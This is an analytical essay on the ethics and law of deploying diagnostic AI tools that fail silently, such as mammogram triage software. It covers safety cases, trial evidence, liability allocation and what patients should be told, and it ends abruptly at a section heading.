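The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

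One remedy is to search for evidence that would defeat each claim. For the claim that no subgroup exceeds the miss limit, the programme could give the tool's results to an independent team and ask it to find one that does. The safety case should list what the team tried, including searches that found nothing, so readers can judge how thorough the search was. The team needs enough skill to find such a subgroup if one exists. Picardi and Habli point out that developers often know much more about a new technology than the people who assess it, and they doubt whether regulators are ready to judge machine learning.

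The median NHS hospital trust in the survey by Oskrochi and colleagues had 49 digital tools, and a safety officer who has to write a report on each has little time to test the dangerous ones. Participants in NHS England's focus groups wanted to keep mandatory standards but make them stricter for high-risk products and more flexible for others. That seems sensible, since software that clears women without a radiologist's review deserves far more scrutiny than an appointment system. A safety case is also more useful if it contains the withdrawal rule, because staff then have a reason to consult it again after the tool goes live.

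The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can test for a hazard they have not thought of. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for such hazards. Analysts list the harms they want to prevent and map who controls what, including the software, the clinicians and the information that passes between them. They then consider what would happen if each action on the map were done wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous action.

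For the mammogram tool, one action is sending the all-clear letter. The software might send it before the last image arrives. Or the tool might correctly defer a mammogram that then never reaches a radiologist's list, so the woman hears nothing and assumes she is healthy. In both cases the network could be working perfectly, so testing its sensitivity would not reveal the problem.

Hagiwara and colleagues argue that AMLAS does not adequately address how clinicians and software interact. Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias but offer no detailed way to analyse it. Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately leave poor data and algorithm errors out of their newer analysis, so a hospital needs both that analysis and AMLAS.

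Some of the rules that Hagiwara and colleagues derive are also too vague to test, such as the rule that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the system. Festor and colleagues' approach would turn this into a measurable limit, such as the largest acceptable fall in the number of cancers radiologists find when the tool has wrongly given a low score. A structured search makes analysts less likely to overlook a hazard, but they can still fail to imagine one. The programme therefore has to keep following up women with clear results after the safety case is complete, including those who give no cause for concern.

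## Is it right to deploy a tool that is known to fail silently?

Whether it is right to deploy a tool that fails silently depends on whom it helps and harms, and on what else the hospital could do for those patients. Silent failure alone is not a reason to refuse a tool, because radiologists also miss cancers without warning, and a hospital that rejected every method with this flaw would have no methods left.

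The argument for deployment goes like this:

1. Care with the tool misses less serious disease than care without it.
2. Delay costs lives.
3. The remaining risk falls fairly on patients, and somebody is watching it.
4. So the hospital should use the tool.

INSEAD Knowledge's *AI in Healthcare Diagnostics* briefly warns that hospitals that avoid AI for fear of error or liability may miss out on substantial benefits. This argument depends on an unstated premise that a gain for many patients can justify a loss for a few.

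### Testing the premises

Whether a tool misses less disease depends on how the hospital uses it. In the MASAI trial, interval cancers stayed within the trial's limit when radiologists read mammograms with AI support. But in the simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, leaving low-scoring mammograms unread added up to 141 missed cancers. Queen of Hearts detects more blocked arteries than the ST-elevation criteria, but a hospital that used it instead of troponin tests would send home patients with heart attacks.

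The number of errors is also a poor guide to harm if people catch some errors more easily than others. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, advises hospitals to consider how easily each error can be detected. Suppose one tool makes ten errors per 1,000 scans and radiologists catch eight of them, while another makes five and radiologists catch one. The second tool is more accurate but harms more patients, because radiologists miss four of its errors instead of two.

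Delay leads to more deaths only if the tool really is better. In the MASAI trial, there were 155 interval cancers per 100,000 women screened with AI and 176 per 100,000 screened without it. If that difference is real, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year and waits a year to adopt the tool will have 21 more interval cancers than if it had adopted it immediately. But the trial's results did not rule out a rise in interval cancers, so adopting the tool early could also do harm. That harm would be hard to reverse if the programme had already let its radiologists go.

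The claim that someone is monitoring the tool for failures is often the weakest part of the case for deployment, since hospitals seldom learn of individual missed cancers. Whether the risk falls fairly depends on the tool, and some tools miss more disease in groups that already get worse care.

### Forty-one women gain and twenty lose

Even if all the premises are true, some patients may be worse off. Suppose a programme replaces one of its two radiologists with a tool, and missed cancers fall from 176 to 155 per 100,000 women. The switch prevents 41 misses but causes 20 new ones, in women whose cancers the two radiologists would have found. The other 135 cancers are missed either way.

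The totals match MASAI's rates if every interval cancer counts as a miss, but the split into 41 and 20 is invented. The trial could not measure this split, because each woman had only one kind of screening. A net gain of 21 could equally mean that 121 women gained and 100 lost. Some loss is realistic, because the simulated switch to the Google tool also missed some cancers that two radiologists had found.

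Do the 20 women have a complaint that the net gain does not answer?

A consequentialist, who judges a policy by its results, would give a missed cancer the same weight whichever woman had it, and so would prefer 155 missed cancers to 176 if all were equally serious. The switch prevents 41 misses and causes 20 new ones, so it does more harm than good if the new misses are on average more than about twice (41/20) as harmful as the ones it prevents. A consequentialist would also count false alarms, overdiagnosis and what the programme does with the time radiologists save.

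Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. The 20 women could say that the programme harmed them by taking away the radiologist who would have found their cancers. Those running the programme could answer that the tumours made the women ill and that the programme only failed to help.

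A closer comparison than either of these is a city that moves an ambulance station to a busier district. A few people in the old district die who would have lived, but more people survive overall. Most of us would probably accept the move, because the service owes help to everyone and cannot be everywhere. Unlike in the surgeon's case, the deaths are not the means of saving the others. Likewise, finding the 41 cancers does not depend on missing the 20.

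The duty not to harm therefore allows the switch but limits it. If the programme could cheaply prevent some of the 20 misses, for example by having a second radiologist read the kinds of mammogram that the tool handles badly, the net gain would not excuse failing to do so.

A third approach is to consider what each woman could accept in advance. Before screening, no woman knows whether she will be one of the 41 or the 20. Her chance of a missed cancer falls from 1 in 568 to 1 in 645, so she has good reason to agree. This is a strong answer if the risk is about equal for everybody.

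Some philosophers would still consider the objections of the women who are worse off under the policy. T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that a policy is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes how Kathleen Creel applies this idea to hiring software. In her view, people whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would exclude fewer people, and not just different ones.

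By that standard, the 20 women cannot demand a return to two radiologists, because the 41 would then have the same complaint. They can demand an affordable arrangement that misses fewer cancers than either option. To answer them, a programme has to compare the tool with other affordable arrangements as well as with its old system.

In practice, the complaint is easy to ignore because nobody knows who the 20 women are. Of the 155 women whose cancers the new system misses, 13% would have been diagnosed earlier under the old one. No woman can show that she is one of the 20 unless radiologists reread her mammogram as they would have under the old system.

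### When one group bears the loss

A woman would no longer have reason to agree to the tool in advance if she could tell that it was likely to leave her worse off. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 women belong to a group that had few examples in the tool's training data.

| | Women | Missed by two radiologists | Misses prevented | New misses | Missed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-served group | 10,000 | 18 | 2 | 12 | 28 |
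| Everyone else | 90,000 | 158 | 39 | 8 | 127 |
| All women | 100,000 | 176 | 41 | 20 | 155 |

The total is the same as before, but in the under-served group the chance of a missed cancer rises from 1 in 556 to 1 in 357. These women have no reason to accept the switch, and their complaint stands even though everyone else benefits. The programme could keep two radiologists for them and use the tool for the rest. This policy would be fairer and would also find more cancers, since it would miss 18 + 127 = 145.

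This works only if somebody has noticed the group. If the group is patients with an unlabelled tumour subtype, as in hidden stratification, nobody can exempt them, and they cannot object in advance because they don't know they are at risk.

### Risks of unknown size

The number of new misses is known in the thought experiment, but a real programme would have only an estimate. If the tool caused 50 new misses instead of 20, the total would be 185, which is worse than before.

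Human reading is uncertain too, but screening programmes have decades of records on interval cancers after human reading, and perhaps a year or two of records on the current version of a tool. Caution is a reason to take steps that the programme can reverse and that will show how large the risk is. It is not automatically a reason to keep the old system, because doing so could mean missing the 41 cancers.

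### The same error in many hospitals

If many hospitals use one tool, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer from the same software. Buying different products helps less than one might expect. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied "systemic failure", in which every available system fails the same person. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' speech recognition services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on

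0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7%

of the recordings. In fact all three failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Improvements did little for the people whom every service failed. When one service got better, only about 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones that the others had both got wrong.

Human judgement is not necessarily more varied than that of AI tools. When Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the dermatologists were even more likely to be all right or all wrong about the same image. But only the models' results were more uniform on darker skin than on lighter skin, so a patient with darker skin might gain less from trying a second tool.

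Hedden and Raghavan think that critics exaggerate the danger of relying on one algorithm. They point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants end up unemployed whether employers use one algorithm or many. This argument does not apply to medicine, because diagnosing one woman's cancer does not prevent another woman's from being diagnosed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if employers hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, and diagnostic tools work in much the same way.

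Still, most women get one screening result from one programme. If the tools are equally accurate, variety between hospitals does not change the expected number of misses. Variety helps a patient only if a second, different system also reads her scan. A shared tool also makes faults easier to trace, as Hedden and Raghavan mention, because all the decisions come from one algorithm.

The greater danger is a fault that reaches every hospital at once, such as a bad update. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements. If every hospital sensibly bought the most accurate tool, a country could end up with no hospital able to notice what that tool misses. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent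 systems* worried about "failure cascades", problems that spread through a system of care before anyone can intervene. They recommended giving each tool a narrow, specific job that hospitals can audit. Health systems can also install each update at a few sites first and keep some sites on a different product.

### Should doctors rely on a tool nobody can explain?

Even a neural network's developers usually cannot say why it cleared a particular scan. Some ethicists argue that doctors should not act on a result unless they can examine the reasons for it.

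Defenders of such "black box" tools reply that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also trusted convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. If an opaque tool finds more disease than a transparent one, these defenders say, choosing the transparent one means more patients will die. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the preference for interpretable tools against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice".

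In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers, checks that the results are not an artefact of the model's assumptions, the tool's track record, and expert judgement. They also doubt that software that explains a tool settles whether to trust it, since the user then needs a reason to trust the explanation.

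"Right most of the time" is a low standard for silent failures. In the screening example, 99.87% of the tool's all-clear results are correct, so a doctor is justified in believing each one, including the twelve that are wrong. Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability settles what to do. If a tool predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms to avoid side effects. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to stay involved in such decisions, so their argument supports software that advises a doctor much more strongly than it supports software that clears patients alone.

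In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that a reliable tool can become unreliable. In their example, a tool learns that patients near a toxic factory tend to have serious cancers. After the factory closes, the tool overestimates the danger, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Because unnecessary surgery is hard to recognise afterwards, they think only randomised trials would reveal the problem.

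Critics also worry about what happens when a doctor and the tool disagree. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has one skin disease, and the tool gives the same probability to another. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask for their reasons, and either of them might spot a mistake. With an opaque tool, she can only defer to it or ignore it, and she may defer because she fears blame if she overrules it and is wrong. If the tool is wrong, deferring may lose the last chance to catch the error.

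This objection is serious, but explanations have not yet solved the problem. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the model's reasoning as without it, and heatmaps barely helped to find errors on chest X-rays. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. A hospital choosing between equally accurate tools should prefer the one it can understand. It should not accept more missed disease in return for explanations unless tests show that the explanations help its staff catch errors.

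### Does the answer change where there is no specialist?

In many clinics, the alternative to an AI tool is a health worker with nobody to consult. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. As a clinical officer types her notes, the language model GPT-4o checks them and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes clinical officer Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow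 alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard signs of a defect that a specialist later confirmed.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, missed diagnoses and death.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
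|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

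The tool improved the clinicians' notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits and was more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* cites an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in which the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16%. Nobody has yet shown that the better decisions recorded in the notes help patients, though they should eventually.

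The panel also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of it safe and 4% unsafe. But that review did not cover green lights, and the silent failure in this system is a green light on a note that contains a dangerous mistake. The trial was also too small to detect rare severe harms.

The review of 1,469 Kenyan visits mentioned earlier studied the same tool and comes closer to the thought experiment. In that review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) report that harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 visits, but that the tool led clinicians to remove all the risk from their original notes in 118. That ratio is smaller than 41 to 20, and it describes notes, not what happened to patients.

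Having no specialist lowers the standard a tool must beat, but it also removes the person most likely to catch the tool's errors. AI Consult suits this setting fairly well because it adds a check without replacing one. If it wrongly shows green, the patient still gets the care the clinical officer had planned, though the green light may stop the officer from having second thoughts. It also costs only about four cents per patient, so it takes little money from other care.

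The case for deployment is weaker when a clinic without a radiologist relies on software to read X-rays and decide which patients can go home. "Better than nothing" is the right standard only if the clinic has no alternative. Often it could send the images to a radiologist elsewhere, or use the software only to decide which scans the radiologist should read first.

Poorer clinics may also have less protection if a tool goes wrong. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. The clinics in the trial already had regular audits and peer review, but other clinics may have neither.

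### Full use, staged use, trials or refusal

A hospital can use a tool on all eligible patients, introduce it in stages, restrict it to trials, or refuse it.

Full use of such a tool is defensible when trials in similar settings have shown a benefit, no group of patients is known to be worse off, and the hospital follows up patients the tool has cleared. The AI-ECG alerts described earlier come closest to meeting these conditions, because patients they miss still get the usual tests.

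Staged use suits a tool that looks better than existing care but might work differently on local patients. A programme starts at a few sites, decides in advance which results would make it stop, and expands only if the results stay within those limits. After MASAI, AI-supported reading of mammograms is suitable for staged use, as long as a radiologist still reads every image. If the programme chooses the order of the sites at random, it can compare those that have started with those still waiting. This gives much of the evidence of a trial without permanently denying any site the tool. AI Consult could also expand this way if somebody checks a sample of its green lights.

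It is right to restrict a tool to trials when nobody knows whether patients will do better or worse with it and a wrong result would go straight to the patient. Software that clears mammograms without a radiologist meets both conditions. Vara's certificate permits the sale of such software, but no trial has yet followed women who depended on a tool alone and counted their interval cancers. Restricting the software to trials delays any benefit, but half of the women in a typical trial would still get it, and the results would help every programme considering it decide.

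A hospital should refuse a tool that is worse than the care it can already provide, or one that shifts harm onto a group the hospital cannot protect. For example, it should not rely on an ECG tool to decide which patients with chest pain can go home when it could do a troponin test. It should also refuse a tool that clears patients without human review if nobody will follow them up, since the hospital would never learn which patients had been wrongly cleared.

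Refusing the tool can harm patients too. In the thought experiment, a programme that keeps its two radiologists sends all-clear letters to the 41 women whose cancers the tool would have caught. Nobody will blame the refusal for their late diagnoses, so a hospital that refuses such a tool should say what evidence would change its mind and set a date to review the decision.

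## Who answers for an error that nobody saw, and what should patients be told?

When an AI tool and a radiologist miss the same cancer, it is usually easiest for the patient to sue the radiologist and the hospital. The developer and the hospital's managers may have been better able to prevent the miss, but their mistakes are harder to prove. Patients should at least be told when software has replaced a human reader, how often it misses disease, and whether anyone later finds a fault that affected them.

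### One missed cancer, four parties

Suppose a 56-year-old woman has a screening mammogram. The tool gives it a low score, a radiologist agrees, and she gets an all-clear letter. Two years later she has a tumour that has spread to her lymph nodes. Reviewers look at the old mammogram and decide the tumour was faint but visible.

| | What they knew at the time | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
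| Developer | The average miss rate, and perhaps that the tool missed more small tumours in dense breasts | Tested such groups separately and warned buyers about poor results |
| Hospital | The advertised sensitivity | Run a silent trial, saved the tool's results and compared them with later diagnoses |
| Radiologist | The low score, but not the reason for it | Read the mammogram before seeing the score |
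| Regulator | The test results that the developer submitted | Required results for subgroups and follow-up after sale |

Only the radiologist could have caught this woman's cancer on the day. The developer, the managers and the regulator never saw her mammogram, but their decisions affected how many women would have a cancer missed.

The error may also be nobody's fault. A tool that works as advertised still misses some cancers, and a competent radiologist can overlook a faint tumour.

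### The responsibility gap

We usually blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2020, Ibrahim Habli, Tom Lawton and Zoe Porter argued that clinical AI weakens both conditions, because a clinician does not fully control the tool's recommendation or understand how it arose. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* calls the resulting difficulty in deciding who is accountable a "responsibility gap". It also describes responsibility diffusion, in which each person feels less accountable and may check less carefully because others are involved.

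People who agree that someone should be "accountable" may disagree about what that means. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates legal liability, the clinician's duties, the hospital's oversight and the vendor's obligations, and finds all of them poorly defined in the studies it reviews. In one study of blood clots in the lungs, radiologists were responsible for the diagnosis, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

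The gap in responsibility for unseen errors is smaller than it first looks. A hospital that never compares its tool's results with later diagnoses is responsible for that decision, even though nobody there could have predicted which patient it would harm. Similarly, a water company that rarely tests its water can be responsible for an outbreak without knowing which customers would fall ill.

If everyone took reasonable care, nobody did anything wrong. But the woman still has late-stage cancer, and she may need money and an explanation whether or not anybody deserves blame.

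### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb legal liability for AI recommendations they had little power to check. The term "liability sink" compares them to a heat sink, a piece of metal that draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

Their argument is based on how patients sue in England. To win against the developer, a patient would have to identify a defect in an opaque product and prove that it caused the harm, which requires expensive experts. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, because the clinician made the final decision. The clinician's employer normally pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, but only if the clinician is found to be at fault. The clinician can ask the developer to share the cost, but would first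 have to show that the developer was liable, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

A doctor may face a negligence claim either for rejecting good advice from an AI tool or for following bad advice, according to the doctors' defence organisation Medical Protection, cited in Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck*.

Lawton and colleagues are less worried about most current radiology tools, which highlight areas of an image and leave the report to the radiologist. This arrangement is somewhat reassuring when a tool raises a false alarm, but less so when it misses a tumour and highlights nothing.

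Some doctors want to keep the responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an essay by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who argue that AI cannot take responsibility for the outcome of a treatment decision, however accurate it becomes. Their argument is persuasive for choices that depend on what a patient values, but it is a much weaker reason to blame a radiologist for missing a tumour when she had 25 seconds to find it after software had scored the image as low-risk.

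### Can a hospital settle responsibility in advance?

Hospitals, developers and clinicians can agree on who is responsible for errors before any occur. A hospital in Shenzhen has done this, according to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*. The developers answer for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they fail to correct. The hospital answers for deployment, staff training and keeping logs. Clinicians answer for the final decision. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together. Patients see these rules when they consent to care.

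The woman's case would go to that joint review, which is better than leaving her to work out whom to sue. But the rules also give clinicians a reason to agree with the tool. Clinicians are liable for the harm if they override a correct recommendation, but may share the blame with the developer if they accept a wrong one. Those who think mainly about their own liability would hesitate to overrule an all-clear, even though overruling it is the only way to catch a silent failure.

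Contracts can also assign responsibility to whoever has the least bargaining power. An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover another's losses, and a vendor can write one that makes the hospital pay for the vendor's mistakes. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework, published by the American Medical Association (AMA) in October 2026, that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and opposes such clauses.

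In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants hospitals and insurers to answer for tools they require doctors to use, and AI companies to carry adequate insurance. The insurance is an important part of this proposal. A law that protected the radiologist without making it easier to sue the developer would leave the woman with nobody to claim from.

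Another option is to separate compensation from blame. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to pay into a shared insurance scheme. A scheme that did not require proof of fault could pay the woman even if everyone had been careful. But it would do little to prevent future missed diagnoses unless developers with worse tools paid higher premiums.

A safety case can help with all these arrangements by naming the person who must act on each risk. If it assigns a particular manager to check the tool's results against the cancer registry every year, and nobody does, it is clear who was responsible for the check.

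### Negligence and product liability in the United States

To win a malpractice claim, the woman must show that her radiologist fell below the standard of care, the skill a reasonably competent radiologist would have shown. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors for relying on faulty diagnostic software. The tool's low score would therefore not protect a radiologist who missed an obvious tumour. If the tumour was faint, the outcome would depend on expert witnesses judging with hindsight.

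The standard of care may rise as the tools improve. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error.

The hospital can be negligent if it adopts an unsuitable tool, skips updates or keeps using one that performs badly. The developer can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn about known limits. In medicine, the developer generally gives its warnings to the doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary". Tolias (2019), in *Explainable AI in Medicine, Confidence Intervals and Warnings*, argues that these warnings should be detailed enough for the doctor to explain the risk to the patient. If this developer knew that its tool often missed tumours in dense breasts and told nobody, the woman has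 a much better claim than if the tool simply missed one cancer.

Claims against developers face two further obstacles. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". Federal law also blocks many state claims about devices with full premarket approval, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but it usually allows claims about devices cleared through 510(k), the route that nearly all AI tools take.

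The woman must also prove that the delay harmed her, which can be the hardest part. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. Some American states allow claims for the lost chance itself.

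### New product liability rules in the EU

It was unclear whether the EU's old product liability rules, from 1985, covered software sold without hardware. A new directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and makes developers liable for defects introduced by their updates. Patients do not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is too technically complex for the patient to prove a defect, the court can presume there was one if the patient shows it is likely.

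EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. The woman's mammogram is two years old, so her claim would fall under the old rules. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier. Britain still has a 1987 law based on the old directive, and Lawton and colleagues want similar reforms there.

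Even under the new rules, a silent failure does not prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a developer states that its tool finds 80% of cancers, a patient whose cancer was among the other 20% may have no claim. Her claim would be stronger if the tool found only half the cancers in women like her and the developer had not said so.

### The HeartWise case

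Courts have decided very few cases of this kind. The closest is *Sampson v. HeartWise* (Alabama Supreme Court, May 2023). The software applied fixed screening rules and may not have used machine learning, but the error was silent in much the same way.

According to the opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), Joshua Sampson went to a clinic in August 2015, aged 29, because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic gave him tests designed by a company called HeartWise. Staff at HeartWise's headquarters entered his measurements into the software, which reported his heart ultrasound as "normal". A doctor at the clinic testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. Sampson died 17 days later of a different inherited heart condition.

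His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. Her negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because interpreting the results was the clinic's job. Her own expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their fifties. The court sent the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors back to the lower court for procedural reasons. It also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise because it found enough evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its programme.

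Bettelheim says the developer was not liable because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. That omits the fraud claim, which may matter more for future cases. A company whose contract leaves the diagnosis to doctors could still be liable if its advertising implies that its tests will find disease.

### Whom does the public blame?

Most malpractice cases settle before trial, and lawyers decide what a case is worth partly by guessing how a jury would react. Researchers can test those guesses with experiments.

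Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a 2026 study by Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues of how people respond when medical care injures a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. In a second experiment, people blamed the hospital significantly less when a doctor combined the AI's input with an independent assessment than when the AI did the main task with little oversight or a doctor reviewed its output.

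In surveys that ask about doctors as well as hospitals, people usually blame the doctor most. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey in which people could name more than one party, 77.4% held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), an American survey, found that 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of doctors would hold the doctor responsible. These results fit the liability-sink argument, although they measure opinions rather than court rulings.

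*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a mock-jury study that is closer to the woman's case. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues described to jurors a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the disease and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the disease. Telling them the AI's error rate also made them less likely to rule against the radiologist.

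When a tool fails silently, its mistake may help the radiologist's defence. This gives radiologists a legal reason to take the tool's warnings seriously but much less reason to question its all-clears. Another study by the same group suggests a partial remedy. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the way radiologists use AI affects how mock jurors judge them, and Bettelheim adds that double-checking the results could lower the risk of losing a case. Reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result could therefore protect the radiologist as well as the patient.

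### Should patients be told that AI was used?

The main argument for telling patients is that they have a right to understand what is being done to them and to refuse it. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients also wanted ways to object when an AI judgement rested on wrong information. A woman who does not know that software did the first reading cannot ask for a second one, or tell a lawyer or a doctor investigating a lump that a tool was involved.

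Trust is another reason to tell patients when an AI tool is used. Malcom reports in *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* that 65.8% of American adults in one survey had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Patients who later discover that a tool was used without their knowledge are unlikely to become more trusting.

The arguments against telling patients about AI are mostly practical. Hospitals use many programs, and patients do not expect a notice about each one. A notice may also frighten people away from a tool that would have helped them. In a survey of 1,276 American adults, people who saw advertisements in which doctors used AI rated those doctors as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, according to Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings*. A signed consent form could also be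 used to pass the risk to the patient. As Hashimoto and colleagues explain, a complication that the doctor properly described beforehand does not automatically make anyone liable.

These objections are reasonable when a tool only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, but they are weak when software clears a patient on its own, because most people assume a doctor has looked at their scan. A programme should correct that assumption before screening, while a woman can still ask for a human reader.

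### What a useful notice would say

"We may use AI in your care" tells a patient almost nothing. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend explaining what the AI does, what could go wrong, who checks it and what the alternatives are. A screening programme that lets the tool in the worked example clear women by itself could write:

> Software checked your mammogram and found no sign of cancer. No radiologist looked at it. About 1 in 790 women who get this result has a cancer that the software missed. If you notice a lump or any other change, see a doctor straight away, even if this letter is recent.

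The last sentence probably matters most, because it guards against false reassurance. The programme should also say if the miss rate is higher for some women, such as those with dense breasts.

A woman deciding whether to ask for a radiologist also needs to know how many of the cancers missed by the tool a radiologist would find. If radiologists would find eight of the twelve, having one read her cleared mammogram would give her about a 1 in 1,200 chance of benefiting. Women would differ on whether that chance is worth asking for.

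When a radiologist reads every scan, the miss rate of the whole service is more useful to patients than the tool's alone. In the MASAI trial, for example, about 1 in 650 women screened with AI support had an interval cancer.

### What the law requires hospitals to disclose

The law on disclosure is patchy. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients that they do so. A narrower California law, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, but exempts those that a clinician has reviewed. Neither law requires the hospital to state how often the tool misses disease.

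The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but this duty covers only listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and most diagnostic devices are not on the list. European data protection law may be more relevant. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, which could well include an all-clear that no human has checked. It usually would not cover a tool that advises a radiologist.

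### When a fault comes to light later

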